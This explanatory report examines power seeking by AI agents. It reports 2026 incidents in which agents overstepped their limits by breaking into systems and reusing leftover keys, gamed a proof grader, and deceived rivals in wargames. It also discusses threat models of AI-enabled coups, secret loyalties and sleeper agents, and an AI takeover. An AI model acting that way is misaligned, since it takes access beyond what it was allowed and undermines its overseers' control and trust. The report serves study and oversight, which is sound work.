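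That rate is more informative than the number of incidents at Anthropic. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious as its four, but presumably few of those runs gave a model both a hacking task and open internet access, as AISI's exercise did. AISI still urged caution because its own design choices had partly enabled the behaviour, according to The Record. The institute also said that the agents' activity showed signs of "novel, potentially deceptive behaviors".

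### When agents seek power for one another

The agents that attacked Hugging Face often helped other agents, whereas none did in Anthropic's four incidents. Overreach explains this help poorly, because some agents sacrificed their own task for the group.

Many of the group's experiments had a serious risk of ruining the exercise for the agent that ran them. Coordinators recruited volunteers, usually agents with little budget left. One agent hesitated because it had a large budget left, but agreed when others urged it on. Another promised to take part, tried to put it off for two hours, and then went ahead after being told that the results would "save hundreds". The agent that first proposed one kind of risky experiment set one up, but cancelled it minutes before submitting its answer because the experiment might spoil the agent's own result.

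By the definitions used here, gaining power for the group's sake counts as own power seeking. But that label is misleading for an agent that gained nothing for itself and expected its run to end. There are also less worrying explanations for what it did:

- The sacrifice often looked cheap, because many agents thought they had already disqualified themselves by seeing a flag they had not earned.
- OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate through an official tool, and believes that this spread to unofficial channels.
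- Agents may have mistaken requests from other agents for instructions.

It may be better to classify the behaviour by treating the group as a single agent. The group was trying to get passing scores for its members, so its attack on Hugging Face was overreach, even though some members did things that their own tasks could not explain. An investigator who compared each agent only with its own orders would find agents giving up their tasks to gain access for others. The investigator might conclude that these agents had goals of their own, and might miss the plan that connected them.

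The power that a group gains can also outlast its members. On 19 July, agents that ran a different OpenAI model and had not taken part in the original break-in found secret keys that earlier agents had left in shared storage. They used the keys to regain administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal systems. A check for leftover access at the end of an operation would have to cover everything that one agent could leave for another.

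It is less clear how far the agents corrupted one another. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. The board may therefore have gathered agents inclined to misbehave and given them an excuse, without changing the others much.

Cheating spread among 100 Google DeepMind agents working on mathematical proofs, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. One agent found a flaw in the automatic grader. The platform added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents looking for good techniques found the fraudulent proofs. The group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

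Cheating on a task is a much smaller step than breaking into a company, so this case does not show that power seeking spreads as easily as cheating does. But it suggests that assuming an agent will behave the same way in a team as it did when tested alone is risky. A command could test a thousand agents separately, find that almost all stay within scope, and still lose control of the group after one oversteps and succeeds.

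### A rare accident or a warning

OpenAI blames the Hugging Face attack on "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible exercises, models that persisted for a long time, and messages from other agents that drew them away from their goal. It also says that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the agents' actions as unsafe.

The attack was unusual in scale, but its elements were not new. OpenAI's agents had been leaving notes for one another since May. In late June, agents on ExploitGym took administrator control of an internal system. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious activity to the exercise and advised that there was no need to stop it. The same elements would be common in military work and could routinely occur together there, though they rarely did in OpenAI's tests. Some targets will be impossible to take by the authorised means, commanders will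 want agents that persist, and large operations will use many agents at once.

Cotra, speaking personally and not for METR, regards the attack as a major warning, and possibly the last one this clear. Earlier in 2026, a typical case of reward hacking was a single agent editing a test so that it would pass. Cotra thinks the attack was more than halfway from that to a full AI takeover. In late August, Cotra expected that within about six months agents would be able to sustain a hidden operation inside an AI company. From there they might gradually gain control of the company's systems and of their successor models.

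That forecast depends on agents developing different aims as well as better skills. The agents in July were trying to pass their exercises and made little effort to hide from people. Cotra replies that they could easily have hidden if they had been guarding against human investigators instead of a scorer. This is a reasonable concern, since most of what they learned to do would serve either purpose. But the incident is much stronger evidence that overreaching agents can cooperate on a large scale than that they seek lasting power.

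Anthropic takes a position between the two. It calls the summer's incidents "valuable warning shots" and its own four cases serious, but sees them as worse examples of known faults rather than a new kind of misalignment. It found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight.

All of these readings rely on incomplete investigations. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on the week from 7 to 13 July. They could not question the research model, and OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report. Their agreement did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. Most of the central agents stopped running at the same moment on 12 July, probably because of an outside cause, so nobody saw whether they would have given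 up their access once they had what they needed. That is the first of the five tests for telling overreach from the agents' own power seeking.

The investigators also had far too much material to read themselves, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse it. They caught it making mistakes and adopting the viewpoint of the agents it was studying. They did not catch it lying, but were not confident they would have noticed. Anthropic, which was examining its own products, also depended on AI models to grade much of its evidence.

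METR agreed by September to investigate the four incidents as an outside check on Anthropic's account, with wide access to records and staff, but it appears not to have published its findings by early December. Three METR researchers have meanwhile assessed Anthropic's broader claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm.

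## How models behave when told to win simulated crises

Agents in the 2026 incidents took power as a means of passing a test, whereas in a wargame the task itself is to gain power over a rival. Researchers have put language models in command of imaginary states and armies, which lets the models threaten, invade and deceive without hurting anyone. The results give some evidence of whether a model takes more than its objective requires, accepts limits and losses, and stops once it has won.

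### Arming without an order to win

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models in a simulated world of eight nations. In each simulation, copies of one model ran all eight nations for 14 turns. Each nation had a history and goals, some of which conflicted with other nations' goals, but was not told to win. It could choose from 27 actions, from trade talks to a nuclear attack. The researchers ran 10 simulations of each model in each of three scenarios. One scenario began with an invasion, another began with a cyberattack, and the third was neutral, with no initial event.

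Rivera and colleagues sorted the models' actions into six levels of severity and gave level x a score of 2ˣ − 4. A de-escalating action scores −2 and a nuclear attack scores 60, so it takes 30 de-escalating actions to offset one nuclear attack. In the neutral scenario, GPT-3.5's average score rose from 10.15 to 26.02. Nuclear attacks made up 0.1–0.2% of the actions of GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat, and GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never launched one. A version of GPT-4 without safety training launched nuclear attacks in about 7% of its actions.

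Every model built up its nations' militaries in every scenario, although disarming would have improved the nations' political stability and standing abroad. It is unclear whether this was more than the task required, though it looks that way, because no point was defined at which a nation would have won. GPT-3.5, playing a nation called Red, justified one nuclear attack partly as a way to "establish Red's dominance in the region", describing the power it sought as Red's rather than its own.

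*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that in 2025 Xu and others found similar results in 12 newer models. Stronger reasoning often made catastrophic behaviour and deception more likely in their 14,400 simulations, according to *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025).

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 151 scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that favoured threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, and nearly all of GLM's were threats. Gemini recommended nuclear use more often than any other model, in 1.9% of its answers, but it was also the most likely to recommend no escalation at all. Models often gave different answers when asked again, and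 all five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, so a single answer is weak evidence of how a model tends to respond.

### Deadlines and concessions

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) gave models a clearer objective and an opponent that could respond. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, both leaders announced an intention and then secretly chose one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. A side won outright if its lead in territory reached 5 points. Otherwise, the winner was the side with more territory when time ran out.

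Nine games had only a 40-turn limit, while 12 had a deadline of between 12 and 20 turns. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games and lost all four of its games against other models. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won six out of eight. It justified one such strike on the final turn by writing that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat".

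The deadline may not explain the whole change, because Payne used different scenarios for games with and without one. In one deadline scenario, Payne told the models that whoever struck first would probably survive, and in another that defeat would destroy their regime. Payne acknowledges that the games cannot fully separate the deadline's effect from the scenario's.

No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or withdrawing. Payne calls this "somewhat alarming", but the models had little reason to concede. The side that took the more severe action generally gained territory, and in several scenarios Payne warned the models that backing down would cost them allies or encourage other challengers. GPT-5.2 did accept some losses without choosing to concede. When it played against itself in a scenario about alliances, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns, even though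 one was slowly losing territory.

The models also kept to some limits that the rules did not impose. Claude often threatened the other side's cities but never chose full-scale nuclear war. GPT-5.2 reached full-scale nuclear war twice, both times because Payne's simulation replaced its chosen action with a more severe one to represent an accident. Gemini deliberately chose full-scale nuclear war once.

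Models that were ahead usually kept pushing instead of consolidating their gains. But the game ended as soon as one side won outright, so nobody could see whether the winner would have stopped.

### Striking a beaten rival

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested more directly whether models use more force than they need. Nine models each advised a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a contest over a resource. Touchent told the models that their leaders expected them to win and that their rival had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. In one version, their side could win only by launching a nuclear strike. In another, the two sides were level, and in a third, their side was so far ahead that it would win without a strike. The table shows how often each model launched a strike in 30 runs of each version, using English prompts.

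| Model | Launch needed to win | Sides level | Already winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 93% | 40% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 33% | 7% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% | 100% | 53% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 93% | 88% | 79% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-Max | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 83% | 100% |

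Claude Opus 4.6 usually launched when it had no other way to win, and never otherwise. Four other models launched every time, even though they had practically won already. The rules did not penalize a launch, and Sonnet argued in one run that it "eliminates all residual risk". The paperclip-making AI in Bostrom's thought experiment keeps recounting its paperclips for much the same reason. The rules permitted launching, so the four models used excessive force but did not exceed their authority. A commander who wants an agent to use no more force than necessary should say so in the order.

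GPT-5.2 launched in all of these runs, but it never chose full-scale nuclear war in Payne's games, where the opponent could strike back. Its restraint there may have depended on the risk of retaliation.

Small changes in wording also had large effects. When Touchent told Sonnet to reason in English, it launched in 93% of the runs in which it was already winning, compared with 37% with the same English prompt but an instruction to reason in Japanese. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) describes a game about sovereignty over Greenland in which wording that emphasised coercion made all eight models more escalatory, while wording that emphasised law and self-determination made models much less escalatory.

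### A president's priorities

Unlike the games described so far, the one in *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) included an instruction from a superior to hold back. In this game, 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, advised a US president during a crisis with China near Taiwan. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulated teams of advisers in the same game. The president's priorities, in order, were to protect American service members, limit damage to a carrier group and avoid escalating the crisis.

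GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 matched the experts this closely on 10 actions and GPT-4o on 9. All the models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o made more use of a new AI weapon for targeting. After a restrained first move, the experts chose aggressive actions in the second move 65% of the time, compared with 73–86% for the models.

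Lamparth and colleagues also ran the simulations without the president's priorities. GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often with the priorities than without them, even though one of them was to avoid escalation. It may have given more weight to the first priority, protecting American lives. With the priorities, GPT-4 and GPT-4o did not fire more often, but they were less likely to choose to hold fire unless fired upon. All three models are now old, but their responses suggest that a limit may have little effect if it ranks below the goals it should restrain.

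### Broken promises in Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players negotiate alliances and then reveal their moves simultaneously, and they can break their promises. Meta's CICERO, which combined a language model with a planning algorithm, reached human-level play in 2022. Payne cites this work as showing both impressive negotiation and a troubling tendency to deceive. But *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 2024 analysis by Wongkamjan and others attributed CICERO's success mainly to better strategy.

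Duffy and colleagues tested general-purpose models without special training for the game. They tracked the promises four models made while playing as France in eight games each. The share of promises broken ranged from 35.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51.2% for Kimi K2. All four broke promises to join an attack or support another player's units much more often than promises to stay neutral.

Some of these broken promises were probably mistakes. An AI judge counted a promise as broken if the model's next orders did not fulfil it. Models without special training often gave invalid orders, especially when trying to support another unit, so the judge could have counted a failed attempt to keep a promise as a broken one.

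*The Secret Agenda* (2025) reports that the organisers of an informal Diplomacy contest called OpenAI's o3 a "Master of Deception". But when one of the organisers, Duffy, tested o3 with colleagues, other players stayed on good terms with it even as its army grew. Its lead over Kimi K2 was larger when players could not communicate. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3's good relationships had made it reluctant to take territory from allies, even though the rules allowed it.

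Orders to be aggressive had a strong effect. Devstral-Small, a small open model, won three of ten games with basic instructions and nine of ten after Duffy and colleagues gave it better tactical advice and told it that its units were "conquistadors, not castle guards".

Payne's games provide clearer evidence of deliberate deception. When Claude took relatively mild actions, they matched its announcements 84% of the time. In the middle of the scale, which included nuclear threats, 70% of its actions were more severe than it had announced. Claude aimed all of this deception at rivals, as an order to win might well require. The games did not test whether a model would deceive the side it was playing for.

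### What playing a part conceals

A model that commands an imaginary state gains nothing for itself, because any territory it captures belongs to the state and disappears when the game ends. A model that wanted power for itself would therefore make the same moves as one faithfully serving its side. Most of the five tests for telling these motives apart cannot work here, because nobody asks for the territory back and the model cannot hold it separately from the state.

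The models may also be acting out roles set by their instructions. Payne found that models playing rising powers reasoned about closing windows of opportunity, and Payne took this as support for a theory of how such powers behave. But Claude attributed the phrase "this opportunity may not come again" to its instructions. Payne calls Gemini "The Madman", but Gemini's instructions described one of the two leaders it played as unpredictable and prone to dramatic gestures.

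Payne replies that each model played both leaders, and that the same briefings led to very different behaviour. The briefings therefore don't fully explain the behaviour, but the models may still have been playing the same part in different ways. Jensen and colleagues found that seven of eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea, in otherwise identical scenarios. The models may have been imitating North Korea's reputation, or they may have judged its interests to be different.

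Models may learn such roles from their training data. Rivera and colleagues suggest that scholars of international relations have written more about how conflicts escalate than about how they calm down. Touchent suggests that Japanese culture, including works such as *Barefoot Gen* and *Godzilla*, could have made models more cautious when reasoning in Japanese. There is little direct evidence for either explanation. *Symbolic Reasoning Frameworks Trigger Memory-Mediated Ecosystem Dynamics in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses such material deliberately. Seven copies of Claude Opus 4.6 play a version of Diplomacy set in ancient China, with characters based on historical and philosophical texts, so a copy that conquers its neighbours may just be playing its character.

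But roles do not always have much influence. Lamparth and colleagues described every member of some simulated teams as a "strict pacifist" and every member of others as an "aggressive sociopath", and found no significant difference in what the teams did.

Calling something a game can also make a model more willing to take part. Several models refused when Touchent asked them directly about using nuclear weapons, but all nine answered when the same decision was a move in a board game. Their choices in the game are therefore weak evidence of how they would respond to a real order.

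### Giving the model something to keep

Researchers could make these games more informative by letting the model keep something after the game ends. For example, the model could move part of its state's budget into a private account, and any money left there would buy it extra computing time in its next, unrelated task. The researchers would tell it that the account cannot help its state and that the state's leaders have not authorised any deposits.

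A model seeking power for itself would have a reason to put money into the account, especially once victory was certain. A model that was only serving its side would leave the account empty, and so would a model willing to overreach to win, because the money would not help it win.

The researchers would also need a version in which they wiped the account at the end of the game. If the model paid in during 20% of games in both versions, a habit of acquiring things or a misunderstanding of the rules would explain this better than a plan to use the money. If the rate rose to 50% when the account survived, the model would appear to value what it could keep. The extra computing time would have to be real, and the model would need to have received it before, or it might treat the account as part of the story.

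The game should also continue after the model has won. The state's leaders could declare victory, order the troops home and leave the model in command for several more turns. The scoring should give some credit for conceding, too. In *Age of LLM* (2026), a two-player war game for language models, a player gets half a point for accepting an ultimatum and nothing for an ordinary defeat, while a peace agreement gives each side one point. If a model still refused to concede a lost position under such rules, researchers could not attribute the refusal to the scoring.

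Even a model that put money into its private account might be playing a corrupt general, a familiar figure in fiction. Researchers could test this by having the account belong to the general in some games and to the model itself in others. If the model put money into the account only when it belonged to the general, it would probably be playing the character.

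## Which principal the power serves

The server agent works for "the command", but in practice several parties would shape what it does. An operator would write its instructions, a commander would approve the operation, a government would set the limits, and a company would have trained the model. Suppose that on Friday the commander wants the server released, but the operator tells the agent to keep it. If the agent keeps it, the operator will see this as delegated power seeking, while the commander will see it as disobedience. Knowing the agent's motives would not settle which of them is right, because the operator and the commander disagree about who had the authority to decide.

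States have long had this problem with their own armed forces, which also gain power on someone else's behalf.

### How civilians control soldiers

The political scientist Peter Feaver, in *Armed Servants* (2003), treats elected civilians as a principal and the military as their agent. *Agency Theory*, which considers whether this idea suits African democracies, explains that civilians choose how closely to monitor the military, which then decides whether to obey based on how likely it thinks civilians are to detect disobedience and punish it. Unlike most principal-agent theories, Feaver's does not assume that punishment is automatic, since civilians may be too weak politically to punish their generals.

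Feaver calls obedience "working" and disobedience "shirking". Even a general who energetically pursues a policy is shirking if civilian leaders rejected it. Generals also advise on what a mission needs, so they can exaggerate a threat or ask for overwhelming force, much as a mechanic can recommend unnecessary repairs.

Civilians want the military to carry out their orders competently, but they also want to remain in charge. Feaver's standards therefore include whether the military avoids undermining civilian control in the long run, even while it follows orders. The server agent could fail this test without exceeding its orders if it took every server it was told to take but left the command unable to use any of them without its help. The command would then have less and less control over the growing number of servers taken on its behalf.

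Feaver holds that in a democracy, "civilians have the right to be wrong", so soldiers should argue against a foolish order and then carry it out. This rule is reasonable for disagreements about strategy but less helpful when the order is to arrest the legislature, or when two civilians each claim the right to give orders. Feaver designed his theory for day-to-day civilian control of the military and was pessimistic about applying it where coups are a danger.

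### The guardianship dilemma

A force strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to overthrow that ruler, a problem political scientists call the guardianship dilemma. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) cites a count of 260 coups between 1919 and 2004, nearly 9% of all changes of leader. The paper rejects the usual conclusion that a ruler who faces a dangerous enemy has to build a stronger army and accept a greater risk of a coup. Its reason is that whoever takes over the state also takes over its enemies.

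In their model, a ruler gives resources to a general, who either stays loyal or attempts a coup. An external threat then arrives, and whoever is in charge has to defeat it. Personal rule is worth 1 to the general, and death or prison is worth 0. The general's choice depends on four quantities:

- b is what the general's present position is worth, between 0 and 1.
- c is the cost of attempting a coup.
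- q is the chance that a coup succeeds. It equals θm/(θm + 1), where m is the army's resources, θ (theta) is the general's competence, and 1 is the strength of the ruler's own guards.
- d is the chance that the army defeats the external threat. It equals θm/(θm + T), where T is the strength of that threat.

A loyal general keeps b only if the army defeats the threat, so loyalty is worth db. A rebel has to defeat both the ruler and the threat, so a coup is worth dq − c. The general therefore rebels when

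d(q − b) > c

A stronger enemy makes d smaller, which makes a coup less attractive. The table shows this with invented numbers. The general has a competence of 1 and resources of 3, so a coup would succeed 75% of the time. Attempting one lowers the general's payoff by 0.1.

| Situation | T | b | Value of loyalty | Value of a coup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak enemy | 1 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.463 |
| Strong enemy | 9 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.088 |
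| No enemy left | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| Strong enemy, but the general is losing privileges | 9 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.088 |

The general stays loyal only in the second row. McMahon and Slantchev show that a ruler who knows how strong the enemy is can always find a mix of rewards and limits that keeps the army loyal, sometimes by making it less effective. The dilemma returns when the general knows more than the ruler. A ruler who expects the strong enemy might provide resources of 3, and the general might then rebel after learning that the enemy is weak. In *Appendix C*, they add that armies have an incentive to misreport threats if the truth would bring restrictions. They also note that a general who was loyal during a war may rebel once the enemy has gone, as in the third row.

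All of this assumes that a coup-maker must still defeat the enemy or lose everything. Paine objects in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* that competent armies often survive a change of regime intact, so they can betray a ruler without staging a coup, by declining to put down a rebellion. An AI agent might have even less to fear from its principal's enemies, because it has no country to lose. A strong enemy would give it little reason to stay loyal unless that enemy would delete it.

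### The Wagner mutiny

Russia faced a mutiny in June 2023 even though it was at war with a powerful enemy, Ukraine. The mutineers belonged to the Wagner Group, a private army paid by the Russian state and led by Yevgeny Prigozhin. After months of feuding with Prigozhin, the defence ministry ordered irregular units to sign contracts with it by 1 July, which would have ended Wagner's independence. On 24 June, Wagner's fighters occupied a military headquarters in the city of Rostov-on-Don and sent a column towards Moscow. Prigozhin called off the advance the same day, under a deal brokered by the president of Belarus.

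The last row of the table describes a general in roughly this position. The enemy is as strong as in the second row, but loyalty is about to lose most of its value to the general, so a coup becomes the better option. A command should expect something similar from an agent with aims of its own, which has least to gain from waiting when the command announces that it is about to lose its access or be replaced.

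The mutiny also shows how a force can obey one principal while rebelling against another. Prigozhin claimed to be acting against the leaders of the defence ministry, not President Vladimir Putin, but Putin called the mutiny treason. The fighters on the road to Moscow were following Prigozhin's orders, so by the definitions used here they were seizing power for him, even though the state that paid them wanted them to stop.

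### Training and coups

Military training is a rough human parallel to training an agent for operations. The United States has trained tens of thousands of foreign officers, partly to instil respect for human rights and civilian control. *When human capital threatens the Capitol* (Savage and Caverley, 2017) used data from 1970 to 2009 and found a "robust relationship" between American training and coup attempts backed by the military (quoted in Turse, *Counting Coups*).

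Savage's *Europe is training military forces in weak states* reports that the risk doubles from 1% to 2% a year in the average case. If the risk were the same every year, the chance of at least one attempt in a decade would rise from about 10% to 18%.

Savage and Caverley argue that training makes the military stronger relative to the government. A government that receives weapons or money can spend what it saves on protecting itself from a coup, but it can't easily offset the skills its officers gain from training. The Journalist's Resource gives some well-known examples, including Abdel Fattah al-Sisi, who spent a year at the US Army War College and later ousted Egypt's elected government.

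Supporters of the programmes reply that they spread respect for human rights and win allies. Both could be true even if training also makes coups more likely. A more serious difficulty is that nobody assigned the training at random. The United States may send more trainers to countries where the army is already gaining influence, or governments may send officers who were already ambitious. A statistical study can adjust for some of these differences but not all of them.

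If the explanation is right, training can make a force more dangerous without increasing its desire for power. The courses taught skills useful in a coup to officers who already had grievances and ambitions. This differs from Turner's worry that training creates the desire for power. Both matter for the server agent, because a slight tendency to seek power that did no harm in a clumsy agent could do a lot of harm in one that had learned to take over networks.

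### How an AI agent differs from a soldier

Soldiers join the army with families, political opinions and a wish to stay alive. Armies try to change some of this but have to work with what recruits bring. A model's dispositions come from its training, and whoever controls the training has far more influence over them than an army has over a recruit's. Some of Feaver's tools are therefore hard to apply to models, because civilians have nothing obvious to take away from an agent with no interest in money or freedom. Such an agent might still act to avoid retraining if it cared about keeping its goals.

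Soldiers can also refuse orders, so a coup leader has to persuade many people, any of whom may hesitate, desert or warn the government. Suppose a coup needs 20 units, each with a 90% chance of obeying. If the units decide independently, all 20 obey only about 12% of the time. If copies of one model control all 20 units and receive the same order, they are likely to make the same decision, so the chance that all of them obey could stay close to 90%. Soldiers influence one another, so their decisions aren't fully independent, but those decisions vary more than the decisions of identical copies would.

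The same uniformity could stop a coup if every copy were disposed to refuse. But the people who train or adapt a model can weaken that disposition with a few days of fine-tuning, and an army has no comparable way to remove its soldiers' capacity to refuse. FitzGerald and colleagues greatly reduced refusals in a military language model because soldiers needed answers to legitimate questions.

### Coups without supporters

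*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), from the research organisation Forethought, develops this into an argument about coups. Even dictators need soldiers to fight for them, officials to carry out their policies, and workers to keep the economy running, and this spreads power through society. If AI systems loyal to one person could do all of this work, a leader could seize and hold power with hardly any human supporters.

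According to one paper, AI systems probably won't be loyal to leaders by default, because there will be pressure to make them follow the law. But the paper describes how such loyalty could arise without anyone planning a coup. In one scenario, a military under pressure from a rival replaces soldiers with robots. It trains them to obey both the law and the head of state, without making clear which comes first. When the two conflict, the robots sometimes carry out an illegal order.

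The argument assumes that AI is much more capable than the systems of April 2025 and that armies hand over a great deal of work to it. But a coup may not require a whole army, since a few battalions have been enough in the past when other forces did not intervene. Forethought also describes a route in which the leader needs no robots of their own, because AI with strong hacking skills could take control of autonomous weapons that the military already has. An agent trained to seize an adversary's systems would have such skills.

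An agent that always does what its principal asks, stays within scope and hands over everything it takes would pass every test for overreach and for seeking power of its own. It would also be ideal for a principal planning a coup. Making delegation more reliable reduces the usual worry about power-seeking AI, that agents will take power for themselves, but increases the danger that one person will use them to take power from everyone else.

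### Secret loyalties

Forethought's other main concern is an AI system that appears to serve its official principal but secretly serves someone else. It argues that the leaders of AI companies are the most likely to create one. A chief executive who had replaced most employees with obedient AI could tell it to make the next generation secretly loyal to the executive. That generation could then pass the loyalty on to later ones, including some that run military systems. In experiments, researchers have deliberately trained "sleeper agents", models that hide a behaviour until a trigger appears.

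A secret loyalty complicates the distinction between delegated power seeking, overreach and own power seeking. Suppose the server agent hands over the server on Friday but secretly leaves access for an executive at the company that trained it. This looks like own power seeking to the command, because the agent has kept power for ends other than the task, but the agent has done exactly what the executive told it to do. An investigator who looked only for signs of ambition in the agent might find none, because the executive is the one who wants the power.

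Some of the tests described earlier would still help. A search for leftover access could find it whoever it was meant for. The test of who should hold an asset would need more options, such as giving the server to a named official or to the developer, because an agent that was indifferent between itself and its command might still favour one of those. But a well-designed secret loyalty might affect only a few decisions, years apart, and a command could not test for every possible beneficiary.

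Forethought recommends examining a model's training data and code as well as its behaviour. It also recommends buying military AI from several suppliers and ensuring that no single person directs enough of it to stage a coup. These measures work even when nobody can tell whom a model is loyal to. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to taking power, but argues that some, such as limits built into the technology, are hard for one person to remove.

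It also recommends that developers train models to refuse to help with coups. This would restore some of the protection that human refusals provide, but agents would have to judge whether an order is legitimate. An enemy could exploit this by convincing the server agent that its commander had joined a coup, much as the operators of the 2025 espionage campaign convinced Claude that they were testing defences. Training would therefore have to make an agent refuse a usurper's orders without making it easy to trick into refusing legitimate ones.

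### What developers tell their models

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, notes that people who seized power illegitimately have usually needed many others to cooperate, and asks Claude to think of itself as one of those "many hands". Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. To judge legitimacy, it should consider whether the power comes through a fair process and remains subject to checks such as courts and elections, and whether the people involved are acting openly.

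If Claude's chain of authority has broken down, for instance because someone has stolen the model or people at Anthropic have bypassed its official processes, the constitution also says that Claude should stop helping and become passive, without deceiving anyone or resisting shutdown. This works well for an agent that has not started its task. If the server agent already controls an enemy's server, becoming passive does not determine who controls it next, and somebody else may be waiting to use it.

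The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec set out a chain of command, with OpenAI's own rules first, then instructions from developers who build on the model, then those from users. They tell models not to adopt extra goals of their own, such as self-preservation or accumulating credentials and computing power, which comes close to banning a disposition to acquire power or resources. They also say nobody should use the models for mass surveillance or to undermine participation in civic life.

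Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models, published in September 2026, places human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. Models must accept shutdown, and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. These requirements would have prohibited much of what happened in the 2026 cyber evaluations. Putting human control first is less helpful when two people claim control. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

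The documents differ in how clearly they apply to military models. Anthropic says its constitution is for its general-access models and that some specialised models don't fully fit it. The constitution therefore doesn't settle how Claude Gov, Anthropic's version for national security customers, should respond to an illegitimate order. OpenAI says its broadest principles guide all deployments of its models, which would include military ones. A model may also fail to follow written rules, as gpt-oss-20b did when it learned to argue its way around its constitution.

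Both Anthropic and OpenAI place their own rules above a customer's instructions, so when the customer is an army, a private company has some say over what the army can do with its agents. In early 2026, the Pentagon refused to accept this from Anthropic.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. The Pentagon had used Claude Gov since March 2025. Anthropic's terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare.

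On 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that AI was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. He also objected that surveillance law had not kept up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. "All lawful uses" therefore gives an agent that can do this much wider scope than it gives a human analyst.

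Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, had said that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. The disagreement was about who sets the outer limits of an agent's scope. The Pentagon thought Congress and the courts should set them through the law. Anthropic thought a supplier could add its own limits, and a customer who disliked them could go elsewhere.

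On 27 February, President Donald Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that the company was a "supply chain risk" and formally designated it as one on 3 March. The Pentagon feared that its agents had a second principal. Its memorandum supporting the designation warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war, and that the model might contain hidden biases or backdoors.

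The evidence for that fear was thin. The court found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, or change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The two restrictions were contractual promises with no technical means of enforcing them. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

The underlying worry still has some basis despite that concession. A developer that has trained a secret loyalty into a model doesn't need access to it after deployment, and the Pentagon's testing before deployment might miss the loyalty. But this risk applies to every supplier, so it supports using several of them and inspecting their training. It is a weak reason to single out the one that stated its conditions openly. Forethought's argument also counts against giving Anthropic the technical control it lacks. A company that could switch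 off an army's agents could stop an illegal operation, but its chief executive would then hold a great deal of power over the army.

On 27 August, the court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, replied for the America First Policy Institute that the judge had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses. This is the stronger version of the Pentagon's case, because commanders whose plans depend on an agent need to know in advance what it will do, and a dispute over terms during a war could be damaging even if the supplier acts in good faith.

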